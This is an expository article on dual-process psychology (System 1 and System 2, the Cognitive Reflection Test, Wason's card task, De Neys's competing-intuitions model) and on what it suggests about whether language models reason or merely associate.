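# System 1 and System 2 as a test of whether machines reason

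## What are System 1 and System 2?

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and almost effortless, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed the terms to ask whether neural networks reason or only associate, moving from one thought or word to another because the two are similar or have often occurred together.

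The usual illustration of the two systems is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10. This gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents.

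According to the theory, a person who answers 10 cents has accepted System 1's first answer, which comes from splitting $1.10 into a dollar and ten cents, without checking it. A person who answers 5 cents has typically had the same first thought, noticed that it was wrong, and worked out the correct answer. Some problems prompt no intuitive answer. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives the example of the square root of 19,163, which people either calculate by a method they know, getting 138.43, or cannot answer.

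Frederick, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave several reasons to think that 10 cents comes to mind first. Most people who get the problem wrong answer 10 cents. People who got it right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but no one who answered 10 cents had crossed out 5 cents. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because the wrong answer had tempted them too. People also do much better on a version with the same algebra and no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, so the bagel costs 12 cents. The crossed-out answers are the most direct evidence, but they cannot show that every solver starts from the wrong answer, and later research suggests that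 many do not.

### Where the labels came from

The idea is much older than its names. The psychologist Jonathan Evans, in *Dual process theories*, finds it in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud, and argues that no recent author originated it. Researchers in several fields arrived at it separately in the twentieth century.

In the study of reasoning, the distinction between System 1 and System 2 grew out of a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, since only an A paired with some other number could break the rule. Around one person in ten gets this. Most choose the A alone, or the A and the 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. In 1975 Wason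 and Evans studied how people explained their choices. Evans (2008) recounts in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* that the participants showed no awareness of having matched cards to the words of the rule. They justified their picks as attempts to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that the participants were consciously constructing reasons for choices that had unconscious causes.

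Attention researchers approached the distinction by studying practice. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, showed four people rapid sequences of frames, each with two consonants, and asked them to look for any of four letters they had just memorised. For each person, the targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the other letters from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the detection rate rose from just over 50 percent to about 90. After about 600 trials, the participants stopped rehearsing the memorised letters and only glanced at them. After more practice at a faster pace, the experimenters swapped the two halves. Detection fell below beginners' level, and the participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 percent, compared with roughly 900 the first time.

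Shiffrin and Schneider interpreted this as a shift from controlled search, which is slow and takes attention, to automatic detection, which is quick and very hard to switch off once learned. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from four people searching for consonants, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary life. In *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982) gave using a fork at dinner as an example of an automatic process, and remembering a telephone number long enough to dial it as an example of a controlled one. They also assumed that practically every task mixes the two.

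By the end of the 1990s there were a dozen or so theories of this kind, each with its own pair of terms, such as heuristic and analytic, associative and rule-based, or experiential and rational. The psychologist Keith Stanovich set them side by side in a 1999 book and, to avoid favouring any one, labelled the two columns System 1 and System 2. This history comes from *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Frederick credits the labels to a slightly later article, *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000). Evans and Stanovich have since given up the labels because they suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They prefer Type 1 processes, which run on their own, and Type 2 processes, which need working memory, the small store people use to hold and manipulate information while they think.

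The public learned the older names from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Its first chapter is titled "The Characters of the Story", and readers have treated the two systems as characters ever since. Kahneman's examples of System 1 include finishing the phrase "bread and…", adding 2 and 2, driving on an empty road and, for a chess master, seeing a strong move. The chess example shows that System 1 includes skills learned through years of practice, as well as reflexes and mistakes. Most of what it produces is good enough to act on.

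### The default and the intervention

Stanovich, Evans and Kahneman all favour what Evans named the default-interventionist model of how the two systems interact. On this view, System 1 first produces a quick answer to a problem. Often this answers an easier question than the one posed, which Kahneman and Frederick call attribute substitution. For instance, people asked about the size of a risk may go by how vividly they can picture it. The quick answer stands unless the person stops to deliberate. Deliberation must hold back the first answer and work out a better one, and it can fail at either. For example, a person may see that 10 cents is the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem and still get the algebra wrong.

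The main rival is the parallel-competitive model, associated with the psychologist Steven Sloman, in which both kinds of processing start together and any conflict is resolved afterwards. Evans and Stanovich object that System 1 is so much faster that its answer would have to be held until System 2 finished. Their deeper objection is that working memory is scarce, and using it for every trivial judgment would leave none for the important ones.

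That scarcity also underlies the claim that people are "cognitive misers", who avoid mental effort when they can. Evans and Stanovich expect people to deliberate only when difficulty, novelty and motivation together justify the effort. People also spend less time rethinking a first answer, and change it less often, when they feel confident in it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. This makes the bat-and-ball problem especially hard, because 10 cents feels so obviously right. Psychologists call problems like this conflict problems. The tempting quick answer differs from the correct one, so a person's answer is a clue to how they reached it.

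### The Cognitive Reflection Test

At Princeton, Frederick had noticed that people who answered 10 cents were less patient about money than people who answered 5 cents. He added two more trick problems to make the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. People think of day 24, but because the patch doubles daily, it covered half the lake one day earlier, on day 47.

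The test doesn't require advanced mathematics, yet people do badly on it. Frederick gave it to 3,428 people in 35 studies over 26 months, beginning in January 2003. Most were undergraduates, who received $8 for filling in a 45-minute questionnaire.

| Where | People | Mean score out of 3 | None right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
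| Crowd at a Boston fireworks display | 195 | 1.53 | 24% | 26% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| Web-based studies | 525 | 1.10 | 39% | 13% |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
| All locations, including five not shown | 3,428 | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

Half the MIT group missed at least one item. Since so many of the respondents came from selective colleges, a cross-section of the public would probably have scored below the overall average.

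Scores also correlated with other choices. Offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60 percent of those with a perfect score chose to wait, compared with 35 percent of those who got nothing right. The two groups hardly differed when choosing between a shorter massage soon and a longer one later. Frederick tentatively suggested that reflection helps where there is a good argument to find, such as the very high interest rate implied by an extra $400 for one month's wait.

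A low score is harder to interpret because the items require some arithmetic as well as self-restraint. A wrong answer may come from failing to check or from being unable to do the sum, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

Retaking the test barely raises people's scores, which eases the worry that it stops working once people know it. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, studied 14,053 online participants who had taken it up to 25 times. Each further attempt added an average of 0.024 correct items, and the whole gain came from the minority who kept spending time on the questions. Retaking the test is different from reading the solutions, however, and a computer program trained on a large part of the internet will have had the solutions in its training text.

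### What a language model does

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Engineers do not write rules into the network but train it on examples. During training, a computer measures how far each output is from the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The network learns whatever regularities in the data reduce the error. These may be shallow, such as which words tend to appear near each other, or closer to a general method for solving a class of problems.

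For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict what comes next. A program splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In one run, called a forward pass, the network takes in the text so far, processes it through its layers once, and outputs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Given "bread and", a trained model assigns a high probability to "butter". Kahneman lists completing this same phrase as an example of System 1, and the basic training of a language model consists almost entirely of this kind of prediction.

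A forward pass involves about the same amount of computation whether the next token finishes a proverb or states the price of the ball, so a model that has to give the price immediately can't spend more computation on a hard question. It can if it first writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Once the text contains the line 2x = 0.10, every later forward pass takes that line as input, and the remaining step is small. The model uses the written text somewhat as a person uses scratch paper.

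A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts many problems, software checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of chains that ended in correct answers more likely. The reward commonly depends only on the final answer, so this training doesn't ensure that a chain is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led to the answer. People's explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful either, as the participants in Wason and Evans's card experiment illustrate.

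Many researchers have likened a language model's single forward pass to System 1 and its chain of thought to System 2. Yet a model that writes "5 cents" may have solved the equation, or it may be completing a well-known puzzle from memory, as it completes "bread and". Either process could also produce a page of algebra before the answer. To study how people reached their answers, Frederick could look at what they had crossed out, ask them how hard they found the problem, and replace the bat and ball with a banana and a bagel. What evidence would distinguish reasoning from association in a language model?

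## What separates deliberate reasoning from association?

People often describe System 2 as slow, conscious, rule-based and usually correct. Evans and Stanovich regard these features as common in deliberate thinking but not essential to it. They define each type of processing by two features and treat all others as correlates, which can be missing.

| Feature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
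| Control | Autonomous: runs whenever something triggers it | Cognitive decoupling: keeps a supposition apart from beliefs | Defining |
| Working memory | Not needed | Needed | Defining |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Correlate |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious | Correlate |
| Method | Associative | Rule-based | Correlate |
| Answers | Biased | Correct | Correlate |
| Content | Tied to context | Abstract | Correlate |
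| Link with cognitive ability | None | Positive | Correlate |

Evans based his definition of Type 2 processing on working memory, and Stanovich based his on decoupling, which means holding a supposition apart from one's beliefs. They consider the two compatible because decoupling takes working memory. The limits of working memory also explain several correlates of Type 2 processing. Because people can hold only a little in mind at once, they have to work through a hard problem one step at a time, which is slow, and those with more capacity do better. A machine without this limit might deliberate quickly, so its speed would be weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

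Speed does not reliably separate deliberate reasoning from association, even in people, who can deliberate quickly and carelessly. Both types can have conscious and unconscious parts. Automatic processes can follow rules, and the rules people use in deliberate thinking may be about particular things as well as abstractions.

Type 1 processing does well in what Evans and Stanovich call benign environments, which offer useful cues that a person has practised using and where nobody is exploiting people who rely on them. It does badly in hostile environments, where the cues mislead or where others, such as advertisers, arrange them for their own advantage. The bat-and-ball problem is designed to mislead. By contrast, certain realistic versions of Wason's card puzzle contain cues that lead straight to the right answer, and cognitive ability then hardly predicts who will find it. A correct answer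 is therefore evidence of Type 2 processing mainly on conflict problems, where the cues suggest a wrong answer.

Some critics had objected to the whole list, arguing that if six pairs of features always went together, only two of the 64 possible combinations would ever occur, yet psychologists observe others. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory needs such perfect alignment, and that one property found in all Type 2 processing and nowhere else would be enough to separate the types. The shorter definition survives the criticism but is harder to apply, because experimenters can time an answer but have to infer decoupling.

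They object to the word "System" for a related reason. Type 1 covers a mix of processes, including emotional responses, innate specialised abilities, and skills practised until they are automatic. These share autonomy and perhaps little else, so Stanovich prefers the term "autonomous set of systems". Some readers also took the old label to imply an ancient animal mind with a newer human one on top, which is a much larger claim than a difference between two kinds of processing.

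### Reasoning from a false premise

If nothing nutritional is cheap, and some vitamin tablets are cheap, then some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This inference is valid even though its first premise is false, since lentils are both nutritional and cheap. To see that it is valid, a person has to set aside what they know about lentils and treat the premise as true. Under that supposition, the cheap tablets cannot be nutritional. Afterwards the person goes back to what they believed about lentils. Cognitive decoupling keeps the supposition and the person's beliefs from affecting each other.

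In experiments published in 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked participants to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. Of the participants, 56 percent accepted this argument, while 89 percent accepted one of the same form with a believable conclusion, that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

Beliefs also led people to accept bad arguments. In the experiments, 71 percent of participants agreed that if nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. If some cigarettes were cheap but the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. Participants responded to both logic and belief, and belief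 made a bigger difference when the argument was invalid.

Evans and Stanovich argue that people need decoupling to run thought experiments and to consider the consequences of an action before taking it. They see this as the main difference between human thinking and that of other animals.

### Ability and inclination

Stanovich divides Type 2 processing in two, which gives the mind three parts. The autonomous mind produces Type 1 responses. The algorithmic mind can hold back a response and sustain a supposition, and differences in this capacity appear as differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The reflective mind contains a person's goals and thinking dispositions, such as the habit of looking for other points of view or matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence.

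In the bat-and-ball problem, the autonomous mind produces the answer 10 cents. The reflective mind starts the check, and the algorithmic mind suppresses the first answer and does the algebra. A person may therefore fail because they lack the capacity or because they aren't disposed to check. Evans and colleagues found evidence of the second cause in 2010. People of higher ability could resist the pull of their beliefs, but did so only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically.

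People with the capacity and inclination to reason can still get a problem wrong if they never learned the rule it requires. In studies that the psychologist Magda Osman reviewed in 2004, teaching people the relevant logic considerably improved their performance on Wason's card puzzle. This evidence is ambiguous, because Osman attributed the large gains to a clearer understanding of what the puzzle required. Still, not knowing the rule is a third possible cause of a wrong answer, for machines as well as people.

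### What association is

Philosophers have tried for centuries to explain thought by association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes the central idea as explaining how a creature thinks by its past experience. Thunder brings lightning to mind because the two have occurred together before, and a wolf may bring a dog to mind because they look alike.

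*The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) is the best-known attempt to separate reasoning from association. It proposes an associative system, whose computations reflect similarity and closeness in time, and a rule-based system, which works on symbols with logical content and variables. A variable can stand for anything, so the rule "if every A is a B, and x is an A, then x is a B" applies to invented animals as well as to robins, no matter how similar x is to a typical A.

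Similarity affects people's judgments. In a 1990 study, most people thought the argument "robins have an ulnar artery, therefore birds do" was stronger than "robins have an ulnar artery, therefore ostriches do." But ostriches are birds, so if all birds have the artery, ostriches do too, and the second argument must be at least as strong. Sloman interprets this as people judging the arguments by similarity, since robins are more similar to the general idea of a bird than to an ostrich.

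Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, accepted that distinguishing associative from rule-based reasoning might be useful but found Sloman's version of the distinction blurred. In places, Sloman credited the associative system with the predictions of a sophisticated statistician, which go well beyond similarity and closeness in time. Gigerenzer and Regier suggested a stricter definition, under which an inference is associative if and only if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. This definition is more useful for a test because an experimenter can change a problem's surface features while keeping its logic, which should change an associative answer but not a rule-based one.

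### Believing two answers at once

Sloman's evidence for two separate systems was that people can believe two contradictory answers at the same time, a test he called Criterion S. His main example is a problem by Kahneman and Amos Tversky about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. The problem asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In some trials, more than 80 percent of people chose the second. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sloman reported that he agreed with this argument and still felt that the feminist bank teller was more likely.

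Steven Sloman compared the experience of holding two contradictory answers at once to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them equal. He argued that a single reasoning system should give one answer to a question at a time, so two contradictory answers that persist together imply more than one system. His argument depends on a broad sense of "belief", which includes a feeling that an answer is right even when it is too weak to act on.

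Sloman's argument also depends on people holding both answers at once, and Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-System Hypothesis*, found no good evidence that they do. People might hold one answer and then the other. Sloman had asked five colleagues whether the Linda problem felt more like the Müller-Lyer illusion or like the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see in either of two orientations but never both at once. All five chose the Müller-Lyer illusion. Mugg gives their answers little weight because they were psychologists introspecting about a theory they already knew.

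Gigerenzer and Regier thought that many participants might not be making a mistake. About 30 to 40 percent seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, which makes the popular answer reasonable. Two conflicting answers may therefore come from an ambiguous question.

Evans and Stanovich disagree for a different reason, denying that two processes must produce contradictory beliefs to be in conflict. On their default-interventionist model, someone who accepts 10 cents without checking never works out a second answer that could contradict the first, even though Type 1 processing produced that first answer. Criterion S would therefore miss the most common case. Likewise, a single confident answer from a machine would not show which process had produced it.

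### Intuition follows rules too

In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer reject the split between association and rules. They argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgment". Even visual illusions fit this pattern. A flat disc shaded on its upper part looks like a hollow, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a bump. The brain behaves as though light comes from above and infers depth from the position of the shadow, without deliberation.

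On one view, people can use the same rule intuitively or deliberately. A baseball fielder catches a high ball by watching it and adjusting running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant, usually without being able to say so. Sailors learn the rule deliberately to avoid collisions, changing course if another boat stays at a constant angle. On this view, the difference depends on how practised the person is and how much attention they can spare.

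Evans and Stanovich agree that a computer program can model any intuitive process, and that in this sense all thinking follows rules. But they think this has no bearing on whether one mechanism or two produces the judgments. They also find it hard to see why wrong answers would so often be the same systematic mistake, not random errors, if they came from a single process failing.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's reply holds partly because they define "rule" broadly enough to include unconscious associations and judgments of similarity, but a definition that broad can't separate reasoning from association. Their distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to one is more useful. A falling apple conforms to Newton's laws without representing them, while a person who gets up when the alarm sounds has a mental representation of the alarm and what it means. A neural network whose answers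 fit a rule could be following the rule or merely conforming to it.

### One answer, two routes

Practice moves a skill from Type 2 to Type 1, as Shiffrin and Schneider showed with people who practiced searching for letters. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer give the example of a novice pianist, who must attend to the rules of music that a concert pianist follows almost without awareness. Attention can even hurt an expert's performance. Experienced golfers played worse when told to attend to their swing, although the same instruction made novices more accurate. Experienced handball players judged a game scene better with no time to think than with 45 seconds to inspect it.

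Sloman's example is working out change at a cash register, where the answer sometimes comes to mind and sometimes takes arithmetic. A clerk who sells $17 tickets all day might remember that six cost $102, while a new colleague gets the same figure by adding 60 and 42. If a customer wants 23 tickets, which neither has sold before, the clerk's memory of common totals doesn't help, and both have to calculate the price, for example as 20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 51, and 340 + 51 = $391. A correct answer to a familiar problem is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it, and an unfamiliar problem of the same kind is a better test.

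### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Philosophers have asked what makes a step in thought an inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with a man who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Drawing this conclusion takes hardly any effort, unlike System 2 thinking, but it is conscious and voluntary, unlike System 1. Boghossian calls it System 1.5 and counts it as genuine reasoning.

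Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, separates reasoning from association by the taking condition: a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He contrasts inference with the case of a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the first is not his reason for believing it, so the two judgments are only associated.

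*Inference and the taking condition* sets out two standard objections to the taking condition. The first is that it requires too much thought, since a child can infer that a friend is hiding behind some other tree without thinking about what supports what. The second is that it leads to a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, the thinker seems to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and that inference would need its own taking, and so on.

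Boghossian answers that taking can be tacit, and that in basic cases it is an intuition that neither rests on an inference nor needs one to be applied. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left simply does so when it comes. Wright (2012), a commentary on Boghossian's earlier paper, concludes instead that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference and that a theory of inference doesn't need it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker form, in which a step guided by a rule built into the thinker's mental architecture is enough for implicit taking.

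Boghossian excludes machines from inference because nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning, only, at most, its designers, builders or users. He chose to study the kind of inference for which a person can be praised or blamed, so the exclusion would hold however well a machine reasoned. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's weaker account doesn't exclude machines in advance.

Part of the demand can be tested without settling the question of responsibility. If the man learns that a canopy covered the street all night, he should stop concluding that the street is wet, because his premises no longer support that conclusion. A mere association between rain and wet streets might still produce it.

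### Marks to look for in a machine

The definitions and disputes above suggest five signs of deliberate reasoning. People often fail to show them, so a single failure is weak evidence against deliberate reasoning. A machine might also show any one of them on familiar problems by recalling what it learned in training.

- It holds intermediate results. On the way to $391 there should be a 340 and a 51, and altering either should alter the answer.
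- It overrides the tempting answer on conflict problems.
- It reasons from suppositions, drawing what follows from a premise that it would otherwise reject, without going on to treat the premise as true.
- It carries a rule to new content, so that unfamiliar names, numbers or subjects don't change the result when the logic is the same.
- It adjusts its effort, spending more on hard problems than on easy ones, including hard problems that look easy.

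## Do people really have two kinds of thinking?

A correct answer to a conflict problem indicates deliberation only if System 1 could not have produced it. Early experiments suggested that System 1 usually couldn't, but later ones cast doubt on this, and psychologists now disagree about how much of the theory to keep.

### The evidence for the theory

If people need time and working memory to solve conflict problems, they should solve fewer when either is limited, and people with more cognitive capacity should solve more. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews the evidence for these predictions. People who give the supposed System 2 answer tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who give the tempting one.

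Experimenters have also restricted time and working memory directly. In 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked people to judge whether arguments were valid, some under time pressure and some at their own pace. The hurried group made more mistakes. In other experiments people had to remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned, and this often made the supposed System 2 answer less common.

None of this shows which answer came first. Bago and De Neys pointed out in *Fast logic?* (2017) that someone who answers slowly and correctly may have started calculating at once and never considered the tempting answer.

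The effects are also modest. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave 1,706 people twelve problems covering six well-known biases. People told to answer with their first intuition got 52 percent right, people told to reflect got 62 percent, and a group given neither instruction got 59 percent. The instruction to use intuition therefore lowered scores by 7 points, while the instruction to reflect raised them by only 3. De Neys takes the small gap as a sign that people can often find the supposed System 2 answer intuitively. However, the experiment had no deadline, so some people in the intuition group may have reflected anyway.

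### Asking for two answers

To see which answer comes first, Valerie Thompson and colleagues had people answer each problem twice, once immediately and once after thinking it over. In experiments published in 2011, people spent little time on their second answer and hardly ever changed the first. But the researchers relied mainly on telling people to be quick, so those whose first answer was right might have deliberated before giving it. Bago and De Neys made it much harder to deliberate before the first answer.

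One of their problems describes a study of 995 engineers and 5 boxers. A participant picked at random is strong. Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? "Strong" suggests a boxer, but there are 199 times as many engineers, so a boxer would be the better guess only if boxers were more than 199 times as likely as engineers to fit the description. In the strictest of the four experiments, a trial went like this:

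1. Four dots appear in a three-by-three grid for two seconds, and the participant memorises their positions.
2. The names of the two groups appear, followed two seconds later by the description, and after another two seconds by the numbers and the question.
3. The participant has three seconds to choose. In a separate test, people who only had to read this kind of problem and click on an answer took 2.9 seconds on average.
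4. The participant rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
5. The problem appears again, and the participant takes as long as they like over a final answer and another confidence rating.
6. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four alternatives. The researchers discarded the trial if the choice was wrong.

The 419 participants across the four experiments also judged arguments in which logic conflicted with belief. Their judgments of these arguments followed four patterns.

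| First answer | Final answer | Group-size problems | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common pattern was a tempting answer that nobody corrected, as the default-interventionist model predicts. Surprisingly, though, 75 percent of the correct final answers on the group-size problems and 88 percent of those on the arguments had been correct from the start. The deadline and the dots did not make quick correct answers less common.

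Pure guessing does not seem to explain the results on problems that combined a description with numbers. When the two pointed to the same group, participants were right both times in 91 percent of trials, whereas pure guessing would have produced the same results whether or not they agreed. Guessing is harder to rule out for the arguments. Even when belief and logic agreed, about 23 percent of first answers were wrong, so some of the quick correct answers to the harder arguments were probably luck.

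De Neys reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas. Theorists had thought that choosing to sacrifice one life to save five took System 2 thinking, yet most people who end up making this choice make it immediately. He also reports the pattern for the bat-and-ball problem, but results there vary. In a pilot test by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 8 of 88 people gave the right answer at first and 28 gave it after reflecting. At least 20 of those 28 had changed their minds, much as Frederick supposed.

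### Doubt without correction

People who give the tempting answer may still sense that something is wrong with it. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has one red marble out of 10, and the large tray has nine out of 100. The small tray gives you a better chance, 10 percent against 9 percent, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles.

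Researchers compare a conflict problem like this with a control version that has no conflict, such as one where the large tray has 11 red marbles and so has both more red marbles and a higher proportion of them. People who get conflict problems wrong typically take longer over them, and are less confident in their answers, than on the control versions. This often holds even under a deadline or a memory load, which suggests that the doubt does not come from deliberation. Some studies, including Travers and colleagues (2016) and Mata and colleagues (2017), have not found the effect.

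In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler (2025) studied a trick question that asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark. Most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. They were less confident in this answer than people who answered ordinary questions correctly, even when they had to answer under a deadline while holding other information in memory. But lower confidence doesn't show that they had the right answer in mind, because a person could sense that Moses doesn't quite fit the story without thinking of Noah.

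### How does System 2 know when to start?

The traditional account assumes that System 1 can't produce one of the two answers in a conflict problem. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity, and thinks the two-response and conflict-detection studies leave little support for it. He accepts that people sometimes correct a first answer by deliberating, but finds that this is rare. He also accepts that experiments can't settle whether exclusivity is true, because no theory specifies how short a deadline must be to rule out deliberation. A defender can always reply that a three-second deadline was too long.

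He therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on timing. Suppose that only System 2 can work out that the small tray is better. On the usual account, System 2 monitors System 1's answers and steps in when it disagrees with one. The switch problem is that System 2 can't disagree until it has its own answer, and it can't have one unless it is already working on the problem. This doesn't arise when no answer comes to mind, so the person has to think, or when someone else points out the mistake.

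Theorists have proposed several ways out, and De Neys rejects each of them.

- System 2 might monitor with very little effort and work hard only when it finds a conflict. But if the light effort is enough to find the better answer, that answer never needed hard thinking. If it isn't enough, the monitor has nothing to compare with System 1's answer.
- A third system might compare the two answers. It would still have to wait for System 2 to produce one.
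- Both systems might always run together, as in Sloman's theory. De Neys objects, much as Evans and Stanovich did, that this wastes effort and makes quick answers wait for slow ones.
- People might never switch on their own. This is consistent, and it explains those who answer 10 cents, but it leaves out those who find the right answer unaided.

De Neys concludes that System 1 must detect when deliberation is needed, and that it can do this reliably only if it can produce both the intuitive answer and the one usually credited to deliberation.

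### Competing intuitions

In the model De Neys proposes, a problem can prompt several intuitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. System 1 continuously compares the strengths of the two intuitions, I1 and I2, to give a level of uncertainty:

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The number of red marbles gives someone an intuition of strength 0.8 for the large tray, and the proportions give them one of 0.6 for the small tray. Then U = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the person starts to think. Comparing 10 percent with 9 percent weakens the first intuition to 0.4 and strengthens the second to 0.9. U drops to 0.5, and the person stops thinking and chooses the small tray. If the intuition for the small tray had started at 0.3, U would have been 0.5 from the start, and the person would have chosen the large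 tray with some doubt and no deliberation, the pattern conflict-detection studies find.

When nothing comes to mind, both strengths are 0 and U is 1, so an entirely new problem always triggers deliberation. De Neys notes that the formula has a weakness, since two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would give 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. But the result is also 0 when there is no intuition, so an entirely new problem would no longer trigger deliberation.

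De Neys suggests that correct intuitions come from practice. Schools teach fractions, and adults have compared proportions often enough that doing so has become partly automatic. He concedes that the direct evidence for this is limited, though some training studies are promising. If he is right, the link with cognitive ability needs reinterpreting, because able people may have better intuitions and less need to correct them. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, concluded that cognitive ability and thinking style both help people resolve conflicts, but through different mechanisms. This fits Stanovich's distinction between ability and inclination.

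The journal printed 34 commentaries with De Neys's article. One group of commentators doubted that System 1 could produce the answer 5 cents. Subtracting 1.00 from 1.10 is automatic for most adults, but solving the equation is not, and someone who remembers the riddle's answer still has to calculate when the prices change. They asked why people would need System 2 if System 1 could do all that. They suggested that the competing intuition might be only a suspicion that 10 cents is wrong, or a feeling that the problem calls for algebra. This would solve the switch problem without giving System 1 the answer. It also fits the conflict-detection results, which are evidence of doubt but not of a second answer.

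The same commentators objected that an instruction to think carefully can start deliberation, which the model doesn't explain. They added that a rejected answer can still feel right, although the model implies that deliberation should have weakened it.

Another objection is that people who quickly give a correct answer may be responding to surface features that usually accompany a valid conclusion, without registering its validity. Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) are among those who suggest this, and De Neys treats it as an open question. In the group-size problems, for example, a person can answer correctly by picking the larger group. The same attraction to larger numbers leads people to choose the wrong tray.

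### One process or two?

Other critics would drop the idea of two types altogether. Magda Osman argued for a single process in a 2004 article, and Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul wrote in 2009 that the theories were conceptually unclear and the evidence insufficient. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued that features such as speed, effort and lack of awareness do not reliably occur together. On a single-process view, intuition and deliberation differ only in degree.

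Forst and Glöckner tested this view in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026). They had 128 people each make 60 choices between two stocks. Four experts had rated each stock as good or bad, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. One group was told to decide quickly and intuitively, and the other to take its time and reflect. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per choice and gave the statistically best answer 91 percent of the time. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds and gave it 87 percent of the time.

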